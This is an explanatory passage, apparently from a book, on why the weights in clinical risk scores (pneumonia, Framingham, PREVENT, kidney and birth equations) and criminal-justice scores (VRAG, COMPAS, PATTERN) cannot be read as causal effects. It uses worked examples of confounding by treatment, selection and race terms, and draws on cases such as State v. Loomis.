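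Caruana and colleagues found the pattern again when they fitted a generalised additive model to the same records. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated its size in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. After adjustment for the other recorded features, the odds of death were about 20% lower for patients with asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain.

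Odds that are 20% lower correspond to a log-odds weight of about −0.22, which would be +0.22 if the designer had recorded the feature as "no asthma".

Invented numbers show how care could produce such a weight:

| | Death rate with ordinary care | Death rate with intensive care | Share who get intensive care | Death rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 8% | 90% | 9.2% |
| No asthma | 12% | 5% | 10% | 11.3% |

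In this example, asthma makes pneumonia more deadly under either kind of care. Patients with asthma still die less often than other patients, because nearly all of them get intensive care. The odds ratio in the records is 0.80, so a logistic model without a feature for intensive care would give asthma a weight of −0.23. If the hospital then decided that asthma patients needed no special attention and gave only 10% of them intensive care, their death rate would rise from 9.2% to 18.8%.

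### What the records showed and what the researchers inferred

In the records, patients with asthma died less often than similar patients without it. Several kinds of model learned this pattern, so it did not depend on one algorithm.

Caruana and colleagues write that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which was effective enough to bring their risk below average. This explanation is an inference. They give no figures for how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how they fared there, and none of the 46 features records treatment. The explanation is convincing because doctors do consider these patients to be in danger, but nobody has published a test of it on these data.

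In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. This is a different mechanism, because someone who comes to hospital on the second day of an infection may have a better chance of surviving than someone who waits a week, even if both get the same treatment.

Selection could also contribute, since everyone in the data was in hospital. If doctors admitted people with asthma for mild pneumonia but sent others with mild pneumonia home, the asthma patients in the data would have been less ill on average. The other features would correct for some of this difference, depending on how well they captured how ill each patient was.

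Cooper and colleagues used each patient's most abnormal measurements from the first 48 hours in hospital. Prompt treatment could have kept some of those values from getting worse, so the weights on blood pressure or breathing rate may also include some of the effect of early care.

These explanations have different consequences for someone with asthma who stays at home. She would lose the benefit of intensive care but might keep some of the benefit of having seen a doctor early. None of the explanations implies that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

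### If the score had decided who went home

Cooper and colleagues stated that using their models for admissions required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues gave the same warning about their rules. The assumption is reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old with a mild infection, but it fails for anyone whose risk is low because of hospital care.

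In a clinical score, a weight of −0.22 on asthma would matter most for patients near the admission cutoff. If the hospital admitted patients with a predicted risk of at least 1% and sent the rest home, a patient whose other features gave her a risk of 1.2% would be admitted without asthma but sent home with it, because the weight would lower her predicted risk to just under 1%. This danger remained hypothetical, and Caruana and colleagues do not report that any patient was sent home because of the asthma rule.

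Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had received the same care as those in the training data and so also survived more often. Caruana (2022) writes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model is "rewarded with high accuracy" for such predictions. He notes that the same model would suit a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

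Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by setting the weight on asthma to zero or making it positive. That is safer than leaving it negative, but an expert has to choose the new weight, because it can't be estimated from the records, which contain no patients treated at home. An expert also has to notice the problem first. Asthma stood out because doctors already knew it was dangerous. The weights on chronic lung disease and chest pain raised the same suspicion, but Caruana and colleagues say that nobody recognised these problems in the original project.

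To get better data, Cooper and colleagues proposed randomising doctors, so that some could consult the model and others could not. Randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital would be unethical, since some very sick people would have to stay at home. If patients did at least as well with the doctors who used the model, and more of them were treated at home, the model would have proved useful whatever its weights meant.

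### Death rates that fall as patients get sicker

Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its weight is a single number. For a blood test, a model can estimate risk at each level, and the resulting curve may show where doctors start to intervene.

Lengerich and colleagues looked for such traces in the pneumonia records and in three datasets from the intensive care units of one Boston hospital, which cover 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. They fitted additive models and searched the curves for sudden jumps and for peaks, where the risk rises with an abnormal result and then falls again as the result gets worse.

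They explain the shapes with a simulation. Suppose the risk without treatment rises smoothly with a blood test result, and doctors treat everyone above 100. Patients at 99 and 101 are almost equally ill, but only those at 101 get treatment. If the treatment works, the death rate drops suddenly at 100. If doctors follow the threshold loosely, the drop spreads out and the curve has a peak instead.

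Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the newest Boston data, patients with a moderately high level, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, had the highest risk, and the risk fell sharply at higher levels. The use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood around the clock, rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. For sodium, the risk started to fall at 150 mEq/L, a level at which doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 died less often than patients at 145, the upper edge of the healthy range.

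In the pneumonia data, the risk also jumped when systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell below 80. The older Boston data had jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60. These were smoother in the data from later years, but a rise at age 80 persisted.

A scoring system fitted to the newest Boston data could therefore give fewer points for a creatinine of 7 than for a creatinine of 4. Someone who read the points as effects would conclude that worse kidney failure is safer. APACHE II, a widely used intensive care score, avoids this because its designers chose points that never fall as creatinine rises. Its points match the likely danger of kidney failure better but fit the recorded death rates less well.

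The evidence that treatment explains the pattern is stronger here than for asthma, because the newest Boston records include treatments, and their use shifts near the levels where the risk changes direction. It is still indirect. The peak could also appear if many people with very high creatinine were stable, long-term dialysis patients, while a level of 4 more often meant that the kidneys had just failed. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that wider use of dialysis might help patients with moderate levels, but a curve of death rates can't establish this. They acknowledge that some jumps may come from sparse data and that showing a causal link would require prospective studies.

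### Treated blood pressure

Treatment can also make a group look more dangerous than it is. The Framingham score was the first widely adopted score for preventing heart disease, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, and it asks whether a person takes medicine for high blood pressure. In the version from 2008, which predicts cardiovascular disease in general, the weight on blood pressure depends on the answer:

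| Weight on the natural logarithm of systolic pressure | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.76157 | 2.82263 |
| Men | 1.93303 | 1.99881 |

These weights add up on a scale much like log-odds, the logarithm of the rate at which people fall ill. The logarithm of a pressure of 140 is 4.94, so the small difference between the treated and untreated weights adds 4.94 × (1.99881 − 1.93303) = 0.325 for a treated man with that pressure. His predicted rate of disease is therefore about 38% higher than that of an untreated man with the same pressure. An untreated man would need a pressure of about 166 to get the same prediction.

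This does not mean that the drug raises the risk. A man who has a blood pressure of 140 while taking medicine probably had a higher pressure before, perhaps for many years, and his arteries may already be damaged. His past blood pressure is a confounder because it led to the prescription and raised his risk.

Comparing two men with the same blood pressure reading also leaves out the medicine's main benefit, which comes from lowering blood pressure.

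The equation gives the wrong answer when used to decide about treatment. Suppose a drug would lower a man's untreated blood pressure from 160 to 140. His blood pressure term would go from 1.93303 × ln 160 = 9.81 to 1.99881 × ln 140 = 9.88, so his predicted rate of disease would rise by about 7%. But trials have shown that these drugs prevent strokes and heart attacks.

The American Heart Association's 2023 PREVENT equations behave in the same way. They predict the risk of cardiovascular disease over 10 or 30 years, and their inputs include treatment with blood pressure drugs and cholesterol-lowering statins. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, report that people on blood pressure treatment get a higher risk estimate than untreated people with the same blood pressure. They list this among the results that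 doctors and patients ask about most often, and attribute it to a longer or more severe history of high blood pressure.

They conclude that the equations can't show how one person's risk would change after starting treatment. Estimating that change requires results from randomised trials. The Million Hearts model, an earlier American tool, included them for this purpose.

Other weights in PREVENT would also mislead a reader looking for causes. After age 70, lower total cholesterol goes with a higher predicted risk, and so does a systolic pressure below 110. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that illness and frailty can lower both readings in old age, which would make a low reading an effect of poor health. For cholesterol, they also suggest survival bias, since people who died earlier from high cholesterol are missing from the data.

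### Three causal blind spots

Doctors often use scores to decide on treatment, but the patients in the data had already received some treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways of handling this, each with what it calls a causal blind spot. A designer can include the treatment as a feature, use only patients who had it (or only those who did not), or ignore treatment.

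Their example of including the treatment is PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. They consider a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes blood pressure medicine and has a systolic pressure of 120. PREDICT estimates her risk at 15%. If her doctor changes the medicine box to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11%. The lower figure is based on women who don't take the medicine, many of whom never had high blood pressure, so it does not show what would happen if she stopped taking her tablets.

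The same problem affects other features that people might want to change. In patients with heart disease, several models have linked obesity to a lower risk of death. Van Geloven and colleagues explain this as collider bias. Obesity is one cause of heart disease, so patients who developed it without being obese may have had another, more dangerous cause, such as a genetic one. A patient who gained weight would still have that other cause.

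A study of more than 17 million adults in Britain found a lower rate of death from COVID-19 among smokers in a model that also included respiratory disease. Smoking can cause respiratory disease, so including this mediator may have removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The researchers had warned against a causal reading, but van Geloven and colleagues report that policymakers at first took the result as evidence that smoking protects people, and that France nearly left smokers out of its plans for shielding people at high risk.

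In the PREDICT example, a model fitted only to untreated patients would not give a doctor the woman's risk without treatment. It would again give about 11%, because the untreated patients are still mostly people who did not need the medicine.

The same error occurs with models fitted only to treated patients. All 58 studies in a review of scores for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, used only patients who had been put on the machine. The stated main aim of eleven of these studies was to help decide who should be put on it. Doctors had chosen those patients because they expected the machine to help, so the scores may not apply to the patients they turned down. The scores also contain no information about how anyone would fare without ECMO.

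A model that ignores treatment estimates what van Geloven and colleagues call the risk under current care. The asthma model is one example, and another is QRISK3, which estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk and helps British doctors decide who should take statins. Some people in its data started statins during the ten years, and its designers did not account for this. A patient may get a low score partly because similar people in the data later took statins, so the score is weak evidence that he can do without them.

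Acting on such a prediction can also make it wrong. If hospitals had used a pneumonia score to send asthma patients home, more of those patients would probably have died, and the old asthma weight would have become wrong even for prediction. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that designers state which treatment a prediction assumes and estimate the risk under each option. Estimating those risks requires causal methods as well as data.

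### Race in a birth calculator and a kidney equation

Some clinical equations have included a patient's race. Reading its weight as a causal effect assumes that someone could change race in a definite way, which isn't possible. A racial category on a medical form can stand in for ancestry, income, neighbourhood, past illness and how doctors treat the patient, and its weight combines whatever the other features leave out.

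A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another one or try to give birth vaginally. In 2007, Grobman and colleagues published a calculator that estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed. It is a logistic model with weights of −0.671 for African American women and −0.680 for Hispanic women. If a woman's other features gave her a 75% chance of success, recording her as African American lowered it to about 60%.

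The outcome is partly a decision by doctors, because an attempt fails when someone decides to operate, so the weight on race need not reflect a difference in women's bodies. If doctors reach that decision sooner for Black women, the data will show a lower success rate, whatever their chances would have been with more time. Marital status and type of insurance also predicted success in the original study, and few people would explain the link with insurance by biology. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones pointed out in 2020 that the calculator left both predictors out.

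Critics worried that the lower estimates would discourage doctors from offering Black and Hispanic women the choice. This is plausible, but the weights alone do not show how often it happened. In 2021, Grobman's group published a version without race or ethnicity that includes treatment for chronic high blood pressure. Its c statistic is about 0.75, much the same as before, so overall it ranks women by their chances about as well as the earlier version did. Its estimates may still not be equally accurate within each group.

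Doctors use the level of creatinine, which comes mainly from muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which is a weight of 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. The equation included this factor because Black participants in the studies had, on average, faster measured filtration than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex.

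Researchers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass. But the equation did not include muscle mass, so it raised the estimates for a frail 80-year-old Black woman and a Black bodybuilder by the same 15.9%. With this explanation, the researchers treated a difference between two averages as a trait of every Black patient.

The factor could affect access to a transplant. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated filtration falls to 20 or below. With the same blood test result, a patient who was not Black might be estimated at 18 and qualify, while a Black patient of the same age and sex would be estimated at 20.9 and have to wait. The national transplant network barred race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to identify Black candidates delayed by the old calculation and apply for the waiting time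 they had lost.

### What happens to accuracy without race

The argument for keeping a race term is that a marker can improve a prediction without being a cause. If the term corrects for a real difference between groups, removing it makes predictions less accurate for some patients.

The researchers who developed the 2021 replacement for the kidney equation measured this. They compared estimates with direct measurements of filtration, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size:

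| Equation | Typical error for Black participants | Typical error for other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race factor left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the factor without refitting the equation would have made estimates for Black patients worse. Fitting a new equation without race made the errors about equal in size, but it turned an overestimate for Black patients into an underestimate and made estimates for everyone else less accurate.

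Overestimating kidney function can delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list, while underestimating it can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug that a patient needs in full, or to turn away a healthy kidney donor. Defenders of the race term can therefore point to patients who might be worse off without it, and critics to patients who lost waiting time because of it.

A better measurement can make the choice less stark. Blood levels of cystatin C depend less on muscle than creatinine levels do. The same researchers found that an equation with both substances and no race term was more accurate than the new equation with creatinine alone, and that its errors differed less between Black and other participants. If race had been standing in for differences in how much creatinine people produce, a cystatin C test can provide some of that information directly from the patient.

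PREVENT made a similar change for heart disease. It is meant to improve on the 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations, which used race. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* says the American Heart Association developed PREVENT partly to end the reliance on race-based variables and partly because earlier models overestimated risk. PREVENT adds kidney function as a feature, and *Redox-Driven Precision Medicine for Life-Course Prevention of Cardiovascular–Kidney–Metabolic Syndrome* notes that its kidney estimate does not use race.

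Doctors can also enter an index of social deprivation based on the patient's postal code. Krishnan and colleagues calculated that, for an otherwise average 50-year-old, the predicted ten-year risk rises between the least and the most deprived areas from 1.6% to 2.0% for a woman and from 2.5% to 3.3% for a man. They caution that one postal code can contain people in very different circumstances, so the index is also a rough marker.

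Leaving out race does not seem to have made PREVENT inaccurate for particular racial or ethnic groups. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that in a test on more than 361,000 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, its predictions matched actual rates well across groups. The paper also warns that accuracy may vary between places and recommends checking the equations locally.

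The new equations change which patients appear to be at risk. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* reports that PREVENT gives lower estimates than the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart attacks, strokes and related disease, and that the gap is larger for Black patients. If doctors kept the same cutoff for prescribing statins, fewer Black patients would reach it. Some would avoid a drug they did not need, while others might miss one that would have helped. We can't attribute the lower estimates to the removal of race alone, because PREVENT also uses newer data and different features.

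## Criminal-justice scores: points that do not measure blame or what to change

Courts and review boards want more from a risk score than most doctors do. They want to know how likely a person is to offend again, but they may also want to know how much punishment the person deserves and what would make them less dangerous. The points in the score address only the likelihood of reoffending.

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), one of the best-known scores for violence, estimates the risk that a man who has committed a serious offence will be violent again after release. Harris, Rice and Quinsey (1993) introduced it in *Violent recidivism of mentally disordered offenders*. In Canada, psychologists often use it to advise the boards that decide when people held after an insanity verdict can leave secure hospitals. A man scores lower if he has schizophrenia, and also if his victim died.

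### Two men and ten points

The State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)* is a form that staff complete within 60 days of a patient's admission. It has 12 items, including these:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | Yes −3, no +1 |
| Victim's injury | Death −2, hospital stay 0, treated and released +1, slight or none +2 |
| Any female victim | Yes −1, no +1 |
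| Age at the offence | 39 or over −5, 34–38 −2, 28–33 −1, 27 0, 26 or under +2 |
| Any personality disorder | Yes +3, no −2 |
| Lived with both parents to age 16 | Yes −2, no +3 |

The largest number on the form is +12, for a very high score on the Psychopathy Checklist, a separate test of traits such as callousness and impulsive behaviour.

Suppose two 24-year-olds have the same upbringing, school record and criminal history, and each gets 1 point for these and their age. One, who has schizophrenia, killed a woman. The other, who does not, left a man with bruises.

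| | Killed a woman, has schizophrenia | Bruised a man, no schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| All other items | 1 | 1 |
| Schizophrenia | −3 | +1 |
| Victim's injury | −2 | +2 |
| Female victim | −1 | +1 |
| Total | −5 | +5 |

Tennessee's form puts both men in its "medium" category, which runs from −7 to 13. But in the data behind the VRAG, 17% of men with scores from −7 to −1 were violent again, compared with 35% of those with scores from 0 to 6. The man who killed someone therefore gets about half the predicted risk of the man who bruised someone, which may be a good forecast but would be a poor basis for sentencing them.

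### How the VRAG got its points

*Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) describes the guide's original sample as 618 violent offenders with mental disorders from a mental health centre in Penetanguishene, Ontario. All were men, and about half had been treated in a secure psychiatric hospital. Over an average of 6.8 years after release, 31% were charged with or convicted of another violent offence.

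The points come from a method that Joan Nuffield had developed for parole decisions in Canada. The designers take everyone in the sample who shares a fact, such as a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and compare that subgroup's rate of violent reoffending with the 31% for the whole sample. Each five percentage points of difference earns one point, positive if the subgroup did worse than average and negative if it did better. Working backwards from the form gives the approximate rates:

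| Fact | Points | Implied rate of violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | −3 | 16% |
| No schizophrenia | +1 | 36% |
| Victim died | −2 | 21% |
| Slight injury or none | +2 | 41% |
| Female victim | −1 | 26% |
| No female victim | +1 | 36% |
| 39 or over at the offence | −5 | 6% |
| 26 or under at the offence | +2 | 41% |

Each number reflects how far a subgroup's reoffending rate was from the average for this sample. The method looks at one fact at a time and holds nothing else fixed, so the number is not a regression weight. A suppressor would get no points, because men with and without it would reoffend at the same rate. But the method counts overlapping evidence more than once, as naive Bayes does. If men with schizophrenia are less likely than the others to have a personality disorder or a high psychopathy score, part of their lower risk is counted in all three items.

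The method doesn't explain why killers reoffended less often. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Resource Document on Psychiatric Violence Risk Assessment* (2012), people are generally less likely to repeat a more serious crime, but long sentences make the rates hard to compare. A man who serves 20 years for murder is 20 years older when he is released. Release decisions could also contribute, because a board may free a killer only when it has unusually good reason to think he is safe. Aging and selective release could both lower the reoffending rate without the killing itself having made anyone less dangerous.

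Lawmakers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a terrible crime as a sign of high risk. In 2014 Canada created a "high-risk accused" category for some people found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022) cites research in which the label was more closely related to the severity of the offence than to the danger to the public. In another study it cites, people who had committed severe offences reoffended less often than those who had committed less severe or nonviolent ones.

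### Why schizophrenia lowers the score

A 2022 review by Whiting and colleagues, reported in Medicom's *Schizophrenia tied to increased risk of violence perpetration*, pooled many earlier studies. It found that the odds of violence were 4.5 times as high among men with schizophrenia and related psychoses as among men without them, and 10.2 times as high among women. Most people with these diagnoses are not violent. In studies based on official registers, fewer than one in four of the men and one in 20 of the women committed any violence over 35 years.

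The VRAG's −3 for schizophrenia can be correct at the same time, because its comparison group is so unusual. The implied rates of violent reoffending, 16% with schizophrenia and 36% without, average to 31% only if about a quarter of the sample had the diagnosis. About 13% of the men who were violent again would then have had schizophrenia, compared with 30% of those who were not. Among people in the general population who commit no violence, the figure is around 1%. Schizophrenia is therefore rarer in the violent group than in the rest of the VRAG sample, but far more common than among nonviolent people in the general population, so the sign of its weight depends on which comparison group the designer uses.

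How the men were selected probably helped create this pattern. All had faced a serious charge, but some had committed the offence during a psychotic illness, while others had a long history of antisocial behaviour. Among men selected for a serious offence, those with schizophrenia may therefore be less likely to have the antisocial traits that predict another one. Similarly, among people with gum disease, those with clean teeth are more likely to have an immune fault.

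The variation among published studies fits this explanation. In *Psychosis as a risk factor for violence to others*, Douglas, Guy and Hart combined 885 estimates from 204 studies. Psychosis was typically associated with 49% to 68% higher odds of violence, but the estimates varied widely. They traced part of the variation to the comparison group, such as whether a study compared people who had psychosis with people who had other disorders or with people who had none.

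Rice, Harris and Quinsey, who designed the VRAG, give a different explanation in *The Appraisal of Violence Risk* (2002). They acknowledge that their findings are "at odds" with studies of the general population. They cite research that divided male offenders with schizophrenia into those who started offending early and those who started late. The early starters more often had antisocial personalities and problems with alcohol or drugs, and a minority with antisocial personalities committed most of the violence. Rice and colleagues suggest that early starters are also more likely to come to the attention of professionals and be diagnosed. If so, population studies would include too many of them and make schizophrenia look more dangerous than it is.

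On this account, the population studies are distorted, and schizophrenia itself is unrelated to violence. Rice and colleagues don't take into account that the men without schizophrenia in their sample were unusually dangerous. They also cite a large American study of discharged psychiatric patients, in which schizophrenia was again associated with less violence. But the other patients in that study had psychiatric problems too, so the study doesn't show how people with schizophrenia compare with the general public.

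Some evidence supports their view that other problems account for much of the danger. In *Schizophrenia and Violence*, Fazel, Gulati and colleagues (2009) found that the odds of violence were about 8.9 times as high among people who had both psychosis and a substance problem, but only 2.1 times as high among those with psychosis alone. But 2.1 is still a substantial increase, and it is hard to know how much of the rest to attribute to schizophrenia. If the illness leads some people to drink heavily, drinking is a mediator and its harm is part of the total effect of schizophrenia. If a troubled childhood leads to both, it is a confounder. Fazel, who was also the senior researcher on the 2022 review, told Medicom that there is now good evidence that certain symptoms, such as a false belief that one is about to be attacked, can cause violence.

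Treatment may also have lowered the weight, as it probably did for asthma. Snowden, Gray and colleagues point out in *Actuarial prediction of violent recidivism in mentally disordered offenders* that many studies of mental illness and reoffending start with patients leaving hospital, after doctors have treated their illness. If that treatment works, a board that took the −3 as a sign that a man needed less treatment would remove one of the reasons for his low score.

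### What the revised version left out

In 2013 the VRAG's designers published a revised version, the VRAG-R, which also has 12 items. Wirove and colleagues say that the revision removed "counterintuitive and controversial" items, such as homicide and schizophrenia. Their list of the VRAG-R's items also omits female victims and personality disorders in general, but includes antisocial behaviour and childhood conduct disorder.

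The change doesn't seem to have made the score less accurate. Reviews of the original VRAG found average c statistics of 0.66 to 0.73 for violence, and Wirove and colleagues cite values of 0.66 to 0.75 for the revised version, though these ranges are only roughly comparable because the studies covered different people. Snowden and colleagues had already found that mental-health items might not be needed. They compared the VRAG with a British score for ordinary offenders that uses facts such as age, sex and criminal history. Over two years, the c statistic for violent offences was 0.776 for the VRAG and 0.762 for the British score, although the VRAG did better over periods shorter than a year.

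As with the Rashomon sets discussed earlier, designers could therefore choose between scores of similar accuracy and drop the items that people were most likely to misread. Their choice is weak evidence about whether schizophrenia causes violence, because designers can drop an item for being unpopular or redundant.

Neither version gives reliable probabilities in every population. Rossegger and colleagues applied the VRAG to 206 men in Zurich, and it ranked them fairly well (c statistic 0.72). But among men scoring 14 to 20, 32% were violent again within seven years, compared with 55% in the original sample. In Snowden and colleagues' British data, violent reconvictions in the higher-risk groups were about half as common as predicted. The revised score also greatly overestimated violence among people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible, most of whom had a psychotic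 illness. The points measure distance from one Canadian sample's average, so they can't be expected to give the right rate where the average is much lower.

Tennessee's form includes a similar warning to staff not to assign women a risk category, because research had not shown that the VRAG predicts violence among women.

### Youth as risk and as mitigation

Age has some of the largest weights in the VRAG. A man who was 26 or younger at the time of his offence scores 7 points higher than one who was 39 or older, which corresponds to a difference of about 35 percentage points in the rate of violent reoffending in the original sample. The revised version widens the gap to 9 points.

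Both versions use age at the offence. This helps to sort people into groups with different rates, but a man who attacked someone at 22 still gets the points for youth when he is 60.

Courts often treat youth as a reason for a milder sentence. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. It reasoned that young people are less to blame because they are less mature, more easily influenced by others and not yet settled in character. The point about character is also a prediction, since someone whose character is still forming may change. A 19-year-old can thus be more likely than a 45-year-old to commit a crime in the next three years, but less to blame for the crime being sentenced.

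A judge who sees only the total may not realise that a young man's risk label comes mostly from his age. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) examined COMPAS, a commercial set of risk scores whose formula is secret, and estimated that age accounted for about 60% of the variation in its score for violent reoffending. Stevenson and Slobogin argue that judges should be told this plainly, because a label such as "high risk of violent crime" sounds like a judgment of someone's character. Otherwise, a judge might unknowingly count a defendant's youth against him and then fail to treat it as a mitigating factor.

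In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied how judges used one such score, introduced in Virginia to help them decide which people convicted of nonviolent felonies could avoid prison. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were systematically more lenient with young defendants than if they had followed the scores alone. The researchers found no robust evidence that using the score reduced reoffending, and they think this leniency is part of the reason.

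Stevenson and Doleac interpret these judges' decisions as a conflict between goals, because the judges seem to have known that young people reoffend more but also to have considered them less blameworthy. Their decisions would have been a mistake if the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent crime. But a judge who also considers blame can have a good reason to ignore the points for youth, even when those points are accurate.

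### What *State v. Loomis* allowed

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the judge included his COMPAS scores, which rated his risk as high. The judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

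Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, the scores described groups rather than him, and they took his sex into account. The court rejected the appeal. It accepted that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and it found that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

It did, however, limit what judges may do with the scores:

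| A judge may use a score to help decide | A judge may not use a score to decide |
|---|---|
| whether to divert a low-risk person from prison to an alternative | whether someone goes to prison |
| whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision | how severe the sentence is |
| the conditions of probation and supervision | |

Even for the permitted uses, the score can't be the deciding factor, and the judge has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings that, among other things, the formula is secret, the scores rely on data about groups, and some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate minority defendants as high-risk too often.

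The limits reflect the difference between risk and blame, because the severity of a sentence is supposed to depend on more than the chance of another crime. In practice, the two are hard to keep separate. If two men would both normally go to prison and the judge diverts one because of his low score, the other man's higher score has helped to send him there. A warning in a report may not change much either. A warning helped some participants in Tešić and Hahn's salary experiment, but they were not deciding sentences.

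None of the warnings directly addresses causes. A judge who reads that COMPAS relies on group data could still assume that a probation condition aimed at a high-scoring item will make the defendant less likely to reoffend.

### Three kinds of risk factor

Probation officers and therapists need to know what to change, but much of the VRAG consists of facts they can't change, such as a long criminal record. Bonta, Blais and Wilson (2013), in *The Prediction of Risk for Mentally Disordered Offenders*, say that the VRAG's items were selected solely because they correlated with violent reoffending. They write that scores made up of unchangeable facts predict better than professional judgment but reveal little about how to reduce the risk.

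Bonta and colleagues favour adding "dynamic" factors, such as drug use, unemployment, criminal friends and attitudes that support crime. They consider these factors suitable targets for treatment because they can change in either direction, as when someone finds or loses a job.

But a feature can change without having any effect on crime. Kraemer and colleagues, whose 1997 paper separated markers from causal risk factors, proposed terms that make this clear:

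| Type | Can it change? | Would changing it alter the outcome? | Example for reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker | No | The question doesn't arise | Age at first arrest |
| Variable marker | Yes | No, or nobody has shown that it would | Months since the last breach of prison rules |
| Causal risk factor | Yes | Yes | Possibly heavy drinking |

Douglas and Skeem (2005), in *Violence risk assessment*, applied this scheme to violence. They focused on patients whom clinicians increasingly treat outside hospital, including some high-risk patients who are discharged after a few weeks or even days. A clinician treating such a patient needs to know both his risk status, which is how dangerous he is compared with other people, and his risk state, which is how dangerous he is now compared with other times. Douglas and Skeem list anger, substance use and psychotic symptoms among the promising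 candidates for causal factors, but they call a factor causal only if there is evidence that changing it changes the risk of violence.

According to Rice and colleagues in 2002, no study had tested whether a change in a supposedly dynamic factor went with a matching change in risk. They added that a factor measured only once, before release, works in a prediction just as an unchangeable fact does. A man's hostility in March, for example, is a fixed part of his history by April, even if his hostility has changed since. In some studies, adding such measurements to a score had made its predictions of violent crime worse. They thought repeated measurements after release might be useful for showing when a high-risk man is most likely to offend.

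Even if a factor changes along with a person's risk, that does not prove it causes the risk. A man who starts drinking again may lose his job and then attack someone. His employment and his risk would both change, but getting the job back might not lower his risk while he was still drinking.

Treatment itself can be a misleading feature. Rice and colleagues note that people who complete treatment programmes reoffend less than those who drop out, but that people with antisocial personalities are more likely both to drop out and to reoffend. Suppose 200 prisoners start a programme that has no effect at all:

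| | Start | Complete | Reoffending rate, whether or not they complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial personality | 100 | 30 | 60% |
| No antisocial personality | 100 | 80 | 20% |

Of the 110 people who complete the programme, 34 (31%) reoffend, compared with 46 (51%) of the 90 who drop out. In a logistic model with completion as its only feature, completion would have a weight of −0.85. If the model also included antisocial personality, that weight would be zero.

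Trials and other treatment studies can test whether a factor is causal. Bonta and colleagues describe a review of 26 treatment studies of offenders with mental disorders. Nearly all of the treatments targeted psychiatric symptoms, and the symptoms improved, but reoffending did not fall. In those groups, symptoms behaved like a variable marker. Symptoms may still sometimes cause violence, as Fazel believes. If delusions cause only a few crimes, treating delusions could prevent those crimes but hardly affect the overall rate.

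Bonta and colleagues say that programmes that successfully address the factors they list are associated with less reoffending. This is more relevant to treatment than a correlation between unemployment and crime. But a programme can appear to work because its participants would have done well anyway, so the strength of the evidence depends on how researchers chose the comparison group in each study.

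### PATTERN and credit for programmes

The First Step Act, a federal law from 2018, required the US Justice Department to assess the risk of everyone in federal prison. The department introduced a score called PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. Staff repeat the assessment during a sentence, and some items depend on what the prisoner has done since arriving. These are some of the points for men on the scale for reoffending of any kind:

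| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 26 years old | 35 |
| 26 to 29 | 28 |
| 30 to 40 | 21 |
| Over 60 | 0 |
| Completed one programme | −2 |
| Completed two or three programmes | −4 |
| Completed more than ten programmes | −8 |
| Completed residential drug treatment | −6 |
| Has no need for drug treatment | −9 |

Unlike the VRAG, PATTERN uses a prisoner's current age, so his score falls as he gets older. Completing 11 programmes lowers a man's score by 8 points, and turning 26 lowers it by another 7.

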